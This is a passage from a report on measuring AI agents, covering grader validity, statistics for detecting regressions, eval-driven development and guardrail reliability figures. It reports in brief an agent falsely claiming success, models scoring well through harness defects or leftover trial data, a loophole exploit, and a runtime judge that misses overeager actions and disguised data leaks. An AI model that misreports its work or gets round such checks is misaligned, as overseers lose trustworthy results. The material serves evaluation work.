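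A final-state check may pass an agent that did nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Presumably the agent should have refused many of those requests, and a refusal leaves the database unchanged.

Grading the steps would catch the missing identity check, but it can penalize a valid approach that the grader doesn't recognize. If the grader compares each run with a reference solution, it may mark down an agent that found the order by email address instead of order number. Rules that check the final answer can also be too narrow. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a web task that asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The rule accepted only the words "Acadia National Park", so it rejected the same answer in a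 full sentence. Across five web benchmarks, the official rules rejected 44% of the runs that experts judged successful.

A score for an agent's steps can't replace a score for its results. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or wrong. Between 4% and 14% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, depending on the type of task. On one type, 64% of the steps in failed runs were helpful. The weakest of the five agents had a relatively high share of helpful steps because it gave up early on hard tasks, before it could make more mistakes.

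Using both kinds of score helped a little. Fan and colleagues had models pick the best of eight attempts at each of a set of research tasks. All five models did better when they compared the steps of the attempts that looked successful than when they took the first one that looked successful. The gains ranged from one task to eight, apparently out of 53, since the percentages are all multiples of 1/53.

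### Agreement beyond chance

To test a model grader, researchers have people label the same runs and measure how often the two agree. Raw agreement can mislead, just as overall accuracy does when danger is rare: if 90% of runs succeed, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the grader that passes everything gets 0.

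Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no statistic of this kind. He selected papers to illustrate different failures, and five of the 55 contained no ratings to check, so the proportion doesn't describe the whole field. He estimated that about 80% of the papers omitted, misused or incompletely reported such a statistic, but that figure depends on judgment. When three language models applied his criteria to the same papers, their estimates ranged from 61% to 84%.

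That exercise also tested models as graders, on a small scale. The models and Caban mostly agreed on which statistic a paper reported (0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for several raters), but agreed much less on whether the statistic suited the study (0.54). Between 8% and 10% of the quotations the models gave as evidence don't appear in the papers.

Agreement statistics can't validate a grader that applies one fixed rule, since the rule always agrees with itself. Caban's example is a rule that looks for "Paris" in answers about the capital of France, which passes "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. Only a comparison with human labels can expose such a rule. He cites one by Gurram (2026), in which a grader that searched for expected text had a kappa of 0.05 with each of two people, a single model had 0.57, and a panel of three models had 0.43. The two people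 had a kappa of 0.84 with each other, and adding more models didn't bring the graders closer to that level.

### Model graders against experts

In the best-known early comparison, Lù and colleagues tested 12 model graders against expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. A second expert agreed with the first on 89.3% of a subset. No grader reached 70% precision, the share of runs it passed that had really succeeded. The graders were much worse at spotting side effects, such as an unwanted purchase. When GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right about 7% of the time.

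Some false passes occurred because the grader relied on the agent's claims. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the grader repeated the claim. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its runtime judge to avoid this kind of error.

Newer models do better. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six grading methods with five models on 931 human-labelled runs by phone agents. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and the best result came from a simple method that gave the model the task, the actions and 48 screenshots. The web study used different tasks and measures, so the two sets of figures can't show how fast models are improving. The human labellers agreed on only 88.4% of labels before discussing them, so 90.9% accuracy may be close to the limit of what such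 labels can measure.

The labels contain mistakes too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 runs that the web study had labelled successful and rejected eight of them. In one of the eight, the task called for an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one pictured with a mobile screenshot, so a grader that correctly failed the run would have been marked wrong.

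Several studies report closer agreement on narrower questions. *iPrefBench* (2026) checks phone agents against lists of specific criteria, and *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) divides tasks such as airline bookings into subgoals. *ClawTrack* (2026) scores individual turns against a written rubric. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) grades agents that explain how parts of a neural network work.

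| Study | What the grader judged | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| *iPrefBench* | Success in 100 runs | 0.94 |
| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* | 73 subgoals | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| *ClawTrack* | 50 turns, on four scales | 0.85 |
| Circuit explainers | Final outputs, on two measures | 0.75 and 0.86 |
| Circuit explainers | Soundness of the agent's plan for checking its explanation | 0.48 |

Most of these samples are small, and the researchers were validating graders they had built or chosen. But the graders did well when the question was specific. In *ClawTrack*, three experts agreed with one another (0.87) only slightly more than the model agreed with them. People also disagreed more about whether a plan was sound, which partly explains the low figure in the last row. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* likewise found lower agreement on the steps than on the outcome in all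 three of its settings.

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models against human labels in the largest step-by-step comparison. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but found the first wrong step in only 65.8% of runs. The two strongest models they examined closely called steps helpful too often and had the most trouble with neutral steps, such as following a reasonable link that turned out to be dead. An engineer could use such a grader to find runs worth reading, but it is not reliable enough to identify where a run went wrong.

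The people in that study agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.77, but they had seen labels suggested by three models. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions introduced little bias, though the lower figure means there may have been some. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) avoids the problem by hiding the grader's verdicts from its three experts. It also gives them exactly the same information as the grader, which makes the comparison fair, but if that information omits something important, the experts and the grader will both miss it.

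A larger model isn't reliably a better grader. *iOSWorld* (2026) regraded 128 phone-agent runs with five alternative models and found that the larger ones agreed with people no better, while GPT-5.4 rejected too many runs. Giving the grader better evidence may help more. In *VeriCUA* (2026), the grader inspects the application itself before writing its checks. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the grader wrongly passed 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for an ordinary model judge, but it gave no verdict on 18% of runs.

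### Correcting a pass rate

A team that compares two versions of an agent needs the overall pass rate more than it needs each verdict, and it can correct that rate if it knows how often the grader errs. Sensitivity is the share of successful runs that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of failed runs that it fails. If $p$ is the true pass rate, the grader will report

$$q = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

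Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity passes 80% of runs, the true success rate is (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or about 86%. In 1,000 runs, that means 857 successes and 143 failures. The grader passes 771 of the successes and 29 of the failures, for a total of 800.

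The corrected rate is higher because the grader wrongly fails 86 runs and wrongly passes only 29. For a weaker agent, the correction lowers the rate. If the same grader passes 50% of runs, the true success rate is about 43%. The two kinds of error cancel out when two-thirds of runs succeed.

The denominator measures how well the grader separates good runs from bad ones. It is zero for a grader that guesses, which makes correction impossible. This fits a result from Wang, Gu and colleagues, who compared 30 combinations of method and model. The average of sensitivity and specificity best predicted how accurately a grader estimated success rates, while precision had almost no predictive value.

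The formula needs good estimates of both error rates. If a team measures sensitivity on 50 successful runs and the grader passes 45, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The corrected pass rate in the example then ranges from 79% to more than 100%. A correction based on a few dozen labels can therefore increase uncertainty overall.

The error rates must also hold for the runs the team is grading. The ordinary judge in *VeriCUA* passed 15.4% of failed runs and 69.7% of successful runs on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, it passed 27.9% of failed runs and 75.0% of successful ones. If half of a set of desktop runs had succeeded, a team that used the AndroidWorld error rates would report a corrected success rate of 66%.

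The same thing can happen between two versions of one agent. Suppose the shop's new version writes more confident closing messages, which lowers the grader's specificity from 80% to 60%. The true pass rate is still 86%, but the old correction now gives 90%, so the team may ship the new version as an improvement.

Real graders do treat agents differently. Lù and colleagues compared three ways of measuring success on WebArena, a set of web tasks:

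| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o as grader | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The grader overestimated the success rate by 5 points for Llama, 19 for Qwen, 8 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude. Its error rates seem to differ between agents, because if they were the same, the overestimate would shrink steadily as the true success rate rose. Each figure comes from at most 100 runs, so chance explains some of the variation. But Qwen scored higher than GPT-4o under both the grader and the official rules, while the experts rated GPT-4o well ahead.

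Applying the same correction to all four agents can't fix their ranking, because the formula always gives a higher true rate for a higher observed one. The team has to label a sample of each agent's runs and estimate the grader's errors separately for each agent. It should repeat this whenever it changes the grader's model or instructions.

### When the reviewers change too

Human reviewers also differ in how strictly they grade. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper from October, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that conducts live video job interviews for micro1, a recruitment firm. Between March and August 2026, three people scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, using a nine-part checklist that covered matters such as delays, interruptions and conversation structure. The average scores hardly changed, although the agent seems to have improved.

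The explanation was a new reviewer. Reviewer A scored part of every batch, and Reviewer B joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on. Zhang and Esposito treat each score as a sum:

$$y_{irt} = \theta_t + \gamma_r + \varepsilon_{irt}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the agent's reliability in batch $t$, $\gamma_r$ is the effect of reviewer $r$, and $\varepsilon_{irt}$ is whatever is particular to interview $i$. Within one batch both reviewers scored the same agent, so the average gap between their scores estimates the difference between the reviewers. Reviewer A's scores across batches then show how the agent changed.

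Reviewer B scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than Reviewer A. The researchers removed this difference, smoothed the results, and found that the agent's score rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. A single adjustment for strictness wouldn't have been enough, because Reviewer B was much harsher about delays but reported fewer critical failures.

The method assumes that each reviewer's strictness stays constant and that the interviews are comparable from batch to batch. The gap between the reviewers varied from 0.53 to 0.90, but Reviewer A's scores alone show a similar improvement. The assumption that the interviews are comparable is harder to defend, because the share for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% in the spring and candidates later came through different channels. Easier interviews might account for part of the gain.

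The same method works for model graders. A team that replaces its grader can run the old and new graders on the same batch and measure how much their scores differ before comparing scores over time.

When a pre-release version of the agent got worse, the reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while scores on the nine-part checklist barely changed. Specific questions are easier to grade consistently, but they can miss problems that nobody thought to list.

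Zhang and Esposito also estimated how long a batch of grades stays useful. The agent's scores moved even between logged releases. Someone may have changed a setting without recording it, the model's supplier may have updated it under the same name, or the candidates may have changed. If $P$ is the uncertainty (as a variance) just after a batch and $q$ is the variance that each further week adds, the uncertainty after $s$ weeks is $P + qs$. It matches a change of size $D$ when

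$$s = \frac{D^2 - P}{q}$$

They set $D$ to 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change they saw around a release. With $q$ at about 0.0074 and $P$ at about 0.003, $s$ is about five weeks. After that, a firm that had stopped grading couldn't tell whether a change of 0.20 standard deviations had taken place.

The 95% interval for the five-week estimate runs from 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches are too few to estimate precisely how fast the agent drifts. The calculation assumes that the agent drifts gradually, but most of the unexplained change in the overall score came in one jump in late May. Without that jump, the estimated drift between releases is zero. Five weeks is a rough figure for one agent in one period, and other teams would have to estimate their own.

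The study doesn't show that grading made the agent better, because every part of the service was evaluated and there was nothing to compare it with. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, though their number stayed roughly flat while other tickets and the number of interviews grew. This supports the view that the agent improved but doesn't explain why. Engineers changed the live agent three times in five months, and no entry in the code history cites a reviewer's finding. Zhang and Esposito suggest that firms record which finding prompted each change and deliberately vary how much they evaluate, since both are needed to measure what the grading achieved.

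## Writing the tests before the agent

Once a grader's scores match people's closely enough, a team can start eval-driven development, writing the tests first and shipping only the changes that pass.

### From a failure to a release

Anthropic's *Eval-driven agent development* (2026), a workshop at the company's developer conference, covers the whole practice in one session. Participants start with an agent that works only some of the time, write ten test cases, run them and watch the agent fail. They then edit the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and rerun the cases to see whether the score changes. Finally, they add the eval to the release process so that a version that does worse can't ship.

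For a product already in use, Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on failures, drawn from the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks that developers already do by hand. For a feature with no users yet, *What Is Evaluation-Driven Development?* by Arize, which sells evaluation software, suggests writing 20 to 30 cases based on what the team expects people to do. Each task should be clear enough that two experts would independently agree on whether an answer passes. Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution that passes every grader, to prove that the task can be solved. If a frontier model fails a task in 100 out of 100 trials, the task is usually flawed.

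The team then runs the current agent several times on each new task to measure its failure rate before changing anything. Suppose a complaint leads to a task that the agent fails only 30% of the time. After a useless change, a single rerun would still have a 70% chance of passing, which would make the change look like a fix. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports this pattern in repeated runs of tasks from a recorded benchmark, where recorded failures tended to score better the second time and recorded successes tended to score worse.

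Next the team changes one thing, such as the prompt, a tool's description, a guardrail or the model, and reruns the suite. If it changes two things and the score rises, it can't tell which one helped. Even with one change, the score can be misleading. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, saw a newer model do much better than its predecessor on an eval involving database queries. He read the transcripts and found that the newer model habitually limited how many rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When he fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

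Anthropic separates capability evals, which start with a low pass rate and give the team something to improve, from regression evals, which the agent should pass nearly every time. A capability task moves to the regression suite once the agent handles it reliably. The regression suite can then block releases, and any failure customers find afterwards becomes a new task. Running every test after every edit would be slow and expensive. Arize describes teams that instead run cheap code checks on every saved change, a sample of model-graded tasks on every proposed change, and the full set before a release.

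### The refund example as a test

The shop that paid $400 three times could write two tasks, one with a repeated claim and one with honest returns that look similar.

| Part of the test | Repeated claim | Honest returns |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | One returned chair worth $400, no refund yet | Two returned lamps worth $150 each, no refunds yet |
| Conversations | A simulated customer claims for the chair on three separate days | A simulated customer claims for each lamp on separate days |
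| Permitted end state | One refund of $400, with later claims declined or waiting for an employee | Two refunds of $150, with no employee involved |
| Forbidden sequences | A second payment for the same chair; any payment that takes the total above $500 before an employee approves it | A payment before the agent has checked the customer's identity |

Code can grade both tasks by adding up the amounts in the payment system's log, including any store credit, and ignoring the agent's closing message. The harness has to restore the starting state before each trial, because a refund left over from the last one would change the total. Leftover data can also give an agent an unfair advantage, as it did in some of Anthropic's internal evals, where Claude read the project history from earlier trials.

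The second task, with the lamps, catches an agent that passes the repeated-claim task by refusing any second refund. Anthropic faced the same problem when it built web search for its Claude chatbot. A suite containing only questions that require a search would reward a model for searching every time, so the company added questions that the model should answer from memory. It revised both the prompts and the eval many times to find the right balance.

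The laboratories differ on how closely to test the agent's path. Anthropic found that requiring particular tool calls in a particular order makes tests brittle. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends checking intermediate steps. In its example, an agent fails if it answers a question about the weather without searching the web. That test would wrongly fail an agent that used a dedicated weather service instead. The refund tasks avoid most of this problem because they forbid a few sequences of steps and allow any other path.

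### Testing the guardrail with the same suite

The model may never attempt the second payment, in which case the repeated-claim task would pass even if the guardrail were disconnected. To test the guardrail by itself, the team can send it a scripted series of tool calls without running the model. The guardrail should allow the first chair payment, stop the next two, and allow both lamp payments. Wrong verdicts on such scripts give a miss rate and a false-positive rate, but only for the situations the scripts cover.

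Full runs with the model in place show how much the agent relies on the guardrail. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting attempted and blocked prohibited actions alongside the other measures rather than combining them all into one score. Suppose the old version of an agent attempts a forbidden payment in 2 of 100 runs and the new version in 30, and the guardrail stops every one. The payment log shows no forbidden payments for either version. But if the guardrail's true miss rate is 10%, the expected number of forbidden payments per 100 such runs is 3 for the new version and 0.2 for the old one. The paper also advises setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, so that a team can't choose a threshold its agent has already met.

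A guardrail can get a perfect score on a small test set and still have a high miss rate. If a runtime judge stops 20 of 20 independent forbidden payments, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 60 of 60, the upper limit is about 5%. A coded rule gives the same verdict each time a script is repeated, so the team needs different scripts to test it.

OpenAI's design for a private equity assistant uses the results of both ordinary and adversarial runs to tune its policy. This is a sensible way to close gaps, but the attacks used for tuning are no longer a fair test of the policy.

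### A process model for the whole life of an agent

The most detailed academic account of the practice is by Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*. Their process model has four steps:

1. Define an evaluation plan from the users' goals, legal requirements and the agent's initial design. Rank the scenarios by how severe a failure would be, how sensitive the field is and how much risk the people affected will accept.
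2. Develop test cases from existing benchmarks, domain experts, logs of earlier runs and, where real data are scarce, synthetic examples.
3. Evaluate the agent offline before release and online during use. Grade both the final results and intermediate products such as plans and tool outputs, and send ambiguous or risky cases to people.
4. Analyze the results and improve the agent, either while it runs or by redeveloping it.

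A reference architecture shows where this work fits among three layers of software. The supply chain layer covers planning, data, model selection and system building, and keeps the test cases and offline results in a repository. The agent layer contains the working agent, with its tools, memory and guardrails. The operation layer monitors the agent, evaluates it continuously and sends the findings back to the other two layers.

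Unlike the laboratories' loop, the model also lets the agent adjust itself in use, for example by switching tools after repeated failures. Each adjustment can make the version customers use less like the version that passed the tests. Xia and colleagues warn that too many runtime changes can destabilize an agent, but they don't specify a limit.

Xia and colleagues based the model on a review of 134 academic sources and 27 tools, frameworks and platforms, most of which they found in a search in June 2024. Of the academic sources, 125 evaluated agents only before deployment, and 39 reported using the results to improve the agent. Of the tools, frameworks and platforms, 12 evaluated agents only before deployment, and 22 fed results back into development. They conclude that industry treats evaluation more as a continuing process than academics do. But a paper that introduces a benchmark usually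 has no product to improve, and a tool's documentation describes what customers could do with it, which may differ from what customers actually do.

Two of the paper's results also look doubtful because their counts are identical. The academic counts are 89, 29 and 16 both for whether studies used overall or intermediate measures and for whether they tested the model or the whole system. The counts for the 27 other sources also match. The researchers may have coded both questions as one, or copied one set of figures by mistake.

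### Where the comparison with software tests breaks down

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a small test that fails, writes just enough code to make it pass, and then tidies the code. Eval-driven development follows the same order, starting with the eval. In both, writing the test first exposes disagreement about what the product should do. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret the edge cases differently, and that they have to settle these differences to write an eval.

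Arize points out that an agent's score varies between identical runs, whereas a unit test that passes keeps passing. A team therefore has to set a threshold and measure how much the score varies by chance. The test suite also keeps growing, because nobody can list everything a customer might type, and each run costs money and takes minutes.

Besides the grader errors already discussed, a test can be wrong because it fails an agent for a good solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed a task when it found a loophole in a simulated airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the task's designers had planned. In ordinary programming the test is the specification, but after a failure like this the team has to decide whether to correct the agent, the test or the policy.

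Because of the cost, *Eval Driven Development*, Ip's guide on the website of the DeepEval testing tool, recommends about 100 carefully chosen cases, 500 at most, and three to five measures. It cites a study in which 1,000 curated examples were enough to train a strong model. That study concerns training, though, and a test set serves a different purpose. Careful selection makes each case more informative, but 100 cases still can't reveal a small drop in quality.

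The contrast is weaker for the fixed parts of an agent. The shop's $500 limit is ordinary code, so its developers can write a failing test for a $501 refund, add the rule and expect the test to pass from then on. They need statistics only for the parts a model controls.

### One success and eight in a row

Let $p_i$ be the chance that the agent passes task $i$ on a single run, and let the suite have $T$ tasks. The average of $p_i$ is the pass rate for single runs. The chance of passing a randomly chosen task $k$ times in a row, which researchers write as pass^k, is

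$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^{\,k}$$

If an agent passes each task 90% of the time, it passes eight runs in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Anthropic recommends measuring the chance that every run succeeds for agents that serve customers, who expect the same good result every time. When one good answer is enough, a better measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. For the same agent, pass@8 is almost 100%.

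The 43% figure holds only if all the tasks are equally hard. An agent that always passes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth also has a 90% single-run pass rate, but its pass^8 is 90%. Real agents fall between these two cases. When *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* ran a Claude Sonnet agent five times on each of 87 tasks, the agent passed 19.3% of single runs and passed all five runs on 13.8% of tasks. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have passed all five runs on only about 0.03% of them. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time, so a single run could not have separated its dependable successes from its lucky ones.

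A stable overall score can hide this instability. *AgentLens* (2026) tested one coding agent five times on each of 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user. The agent's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but while it passed 15 combinations every time and failed one every time, its results on the other 16 changed between runs.

Agents can also vary between runs in ways other than whether they succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency of outcome, of trajectory (whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order) and of resources (whether its cost and delay stay stable). An agent that arrives at the right refund through different steps each time is harder to audit.

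Release gates have to allow for chance. If an agent passes each of 20 tasks 99% of the time, a gate that requires a perfect run will reject it 18% of the time, even when nothing has changed. Developers may respond by rerunning the gate until it passes, which makes it more likely to let bad versions through. A bad version with a 30% chance of passing each run has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three runs.

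### How many runs reveal a regression

Suppose the old version passes 18 of 20 runs and the new one passes 16. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about two times in three (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.66). The new version would have to drop to 11 passes for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

To plan a better test, let $p_1$ be the old pass rate and $p_2$ the lower rate that the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% two-sided false-alarm rate, each version needs about

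$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent runs. For a fall from 90% to 85%, this gives about 683, and a common refinement raises it to 686. With the refinement, the requirements are roughly:

| Fall in pass rate | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 690 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 70% | 60 |
| 90% to 50% | 20 |

These figures fit Anthropic's view that 20 to 50 tasks are enough at first, when changes have large effects, and that mature agents need larger or harder suites. They also show that a ten-case gate can catch a broken agent but not a slightly worse one.

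The word "independent" matters, because running 20 tasks 35 times each doesn't give the same information as 700 different tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the variance in scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between repeats of the same task. The standard error of the average over $T$ tasks, each run $k$ times, is therefore about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.143 + 0.040/k}{T}}$$

With 87 tasks run once, the error is 0.046. Running each task five times reduces it only to 0.042, but using the same 435 runs on 435 different tasks would reduce it to 0.021. Adding new tasks is therefore a better way to learn how the agent will do on tasks outside the test set, though repeats are useful for learning how dependable it is on known ones.

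A team can compare two versions more precisely by giving both the same tasks, since a hard task is hard for both. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses two paired tests. McNemar's test counts only the tasks that one version solves on every run and the other doesn't. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successes on each task, so it also counts an improvement from one success to two. Suppose a change to the refund agent breaks 10 of 100 tasks and fixes 2, lowering the number solved from 90 to 82. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.04, while a test that ignores the pairing gives about 0.15.

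Very small differences still take many runs to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that ten runs of a whole benchmark per agent can reliably detect a gain of 2 percentage points, but a gain of 1 point needs about 36 runs. Each run covered the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, according to a summary in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), so 36 runs mean 18,000 attempts per agent.

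*AgentAssay* (2026) estimates that one trial costs between one cent and a dollar. At those prices, testing two versions 690 times each would cost between about $14 and $1,380. The paper adapts a method that the statistician Abraham Wald devised for stopping a test as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the team knows that the old version passes 90% of runs and wants to detect a fall to 85%. It keeps a running score and adds

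$$\ln\frac{0.15}{0.10} \approx 0.41 \ \text{ for a failure}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.85}{0.90} \approx -0.06 \ \text{ for a pass}$$

The test reports a regression if the score reaches 2.77 and passes the new version if it falls to −1.56. These limits give a false-alarm rate of about 5% and an 80% chance of catching the drop. The test takes about 120 runs on average if the agent is unchanged and 160 if it has dropped to 85%, while a comparable test with a fixed number of runs needs about 250. AgentAssay reports a regression only if the drop is also large enough to matter, so a team with a huge suite doesn't block a release over a trivial difference.

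### Fitting the agent to the suite

The more often a team uses the same test suite to choose between versions, the more the best score tends to overstate the true pass rate. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on 50 tasks, and each prompt has a true pass rate of 80%. If chance affects each result independently, the best prompt will score about 89% on average. The team will adopt it expecting a nine-point gain, but its true pass rate is still 80%.

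The usual protection is to hold some tasks back. The team develops the agent on one set, chooses a version, and only then runs that version on the held-out set. All repeats of a task belong in the same set, and so do tasks drawn from the same incident. If the team studies the held-out failures and changes the agent in response, those tasks become part of the development set, and the team needs new held-out tasks, which can come from production failures. Ip describes a faster loop in which a coding agent creates the test data, runs the suite, reads the failures and edits the product until the measures pass. Held-out cases from real customers are especially important there, since the same model may otherwise both write the tests and change the product to pass them.

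*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) tested how well the method that scores best on one set of tasks performs on new ones. It compared three ways of running Qwen3-8B, a small open model: a basic loop, a loop that made a plan and had a model verify it, and a loop that asked for approval before irreversible actions. Each ran twice on 80 customer service tasks from τ-bench, for 480 runs in total. The researchers used 40 tasks to choose the best method and the other 40 to check that choice.

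On the first 40 tasks, the version with planning and verification beat the basic loop by 3.75 percentage points, which is three extra successes in 80 runs. On the 40 held-out tasks, there was no difference. A team that tested only on the first 40 could have shipped a slower, more expensive agent for no benefit.

Their method also protects a second choice that teams make after looking at results. Having found a winner, a team may search for the kinds of tasks on which it does badly, and some kind will usually look bad by chance. Xu and colleagues search for such a weakness on the first set of tasks, using only features known before the run, such as the length of the request or the tools it requires. A rule $g$ gives task $i$ a score $s_g(i)$, and the comparison between versions A and B becomes

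$$\Delta(g) = \sum_i w_i\,(A_i - B_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{s_g(i)}{\sum_j s_g(j)}$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the versions' success rates on the task. The search looks for the rule that most reduces A's advantage. The researchers then freeze the rule and repeat the comparison on the confirmation tasks.

Each planned claim gets one of five verdicts: confirmed, not confirmed, no usable rule found, too few relevant tasks in the confirmation set, or abstained. The method abstains if small changes to the first set would have produced a different rule. Across Qwen3-8B and a second model, it confirmed none of the 20 planned claims and abstained on 14.

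Two versions may still differ in quality when the test does not confirm a difference. Forty tasks give little statistical power, and both models failed many tasks regardless of how they worked. In a simulation with 200 tasks and a planted weakness, the full method found and confirmed the weakness 64.6% of the time. A team with 50 cases can hold some of them back, but will probably be able to confirm only large differences with them.

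### Whether the practice produces better agents

The arithmetic above shows that a large enough suite will detect a large regression, but finding out whether teams that write evals first build better agents requires a controlled comparison. Researchers could randomly assign similar features to teams that write the evals either first or only after a working version exists, give both groups the same budget, and compare failures that customers encounter or failures on tasks that neither group had seen.

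The published evidence for writing tests first consists mostly of case reports. Anthropic writes that evals helped its staff identify problems in Claude Code and guide improvements. Descript, which makes video editing software, now runs separate suites for quality and regressions. Bolt, which makes an agent that builds apps, created an eval system in three months. Anthropic selected these examples and gives no before-and-after figures for the products. Two of the products didn't follow the recommended order. Claude Code began with feedback from employees and users, and Bolt added evals when its agent was already popular. These cases suggest that evals are useful to a growing product, but that an agent can succeed without them at the start.

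Xia and colleagues tried their process model on an assistant for Australian tax professionals. The evaluation exposed redundant searches and irrelevant citations, which the developers fixed. The researchers report no scores from before and after the fixes, had no comparison project and worked mainly on the stage before deployment. They also found that the model matched published accounts from practitioners, which shows that it describes what some companies already recommend but not that the recommendations work.

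Arize and the makers of DeepEval sell or promote evaluation tools, so their guides are partly advocacy, although Arize is frank about the method's limits. Anthropic claims that teams with evals can adopt a new model in days while others spend weeks testing, which is plausible, but the company offers no data for it. A company figure of nearly six times more production success among users of evaluation tools doesn't prove that the tools caused the difference, because those users may have been better organized to begin with.

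A team can check whether its current test suite predicts real problems by running several past versions of its agent through it, including some that later caused trouble. The team has to leave out tasks written in response to those failures, since they would catch them by design. If the remaining tasks still block the bad versions and pass the good ones, the team has some evidence that the suite predicts problems it cares about.

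## Reliability figures reported by companies

A company whose guardrail is already in use can count the guardrail's errors on real work as well as on test cases. Anthropic and OpenAI have published such counts for their coding agents, and broader claims circulate about products from AWS, Databricks and Meta. Each company chose the cases and labels and decided which results to publish.

### Forty false alarms and nine misses

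In March 2026, Anthropic reported how Claude Code's judge performed on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions. The second contained 52 real overeager actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | False alarms on real calls | Missed overeager actions | Missed synthetic leaks |
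|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage, which rereads whatever the first stage flags, removed about 95% of the false alarms but roughly tripled the misses.

A rate of 0.4% means about 40 blocked calls, and sampling error is small, giving a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the calls were harmless, or whether they include the file reads and edits that the harness allows without sending them to the judge. If they do, the judge blocks more than 0.4% of the harmless calls it reviews. At 0.4%, a run of 300 harmless commands has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

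The 17% miss rate matters more and is much less certain, since it corresponds to about 9 misses in 52. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ cases, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The judge missed 9 of 52 overeager actions, so the interval for its miss rate runs from 9% to 30%. It missed 57 of the 1,000 synthetic leaks (5.7%), for which the interval is only 4% to 7%.

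These intervals allow for chance but not for how Anthropic collected and used the 52 actions. The set includes only overeager actions that somebody noticed, so it leaves out any that looked normal. Anthropic also used the set to decide what the judge should read and how cautious the first stage should be, so the judge may do worse on new cases. Outside testers who used different cases measured a miss rate of 81%.

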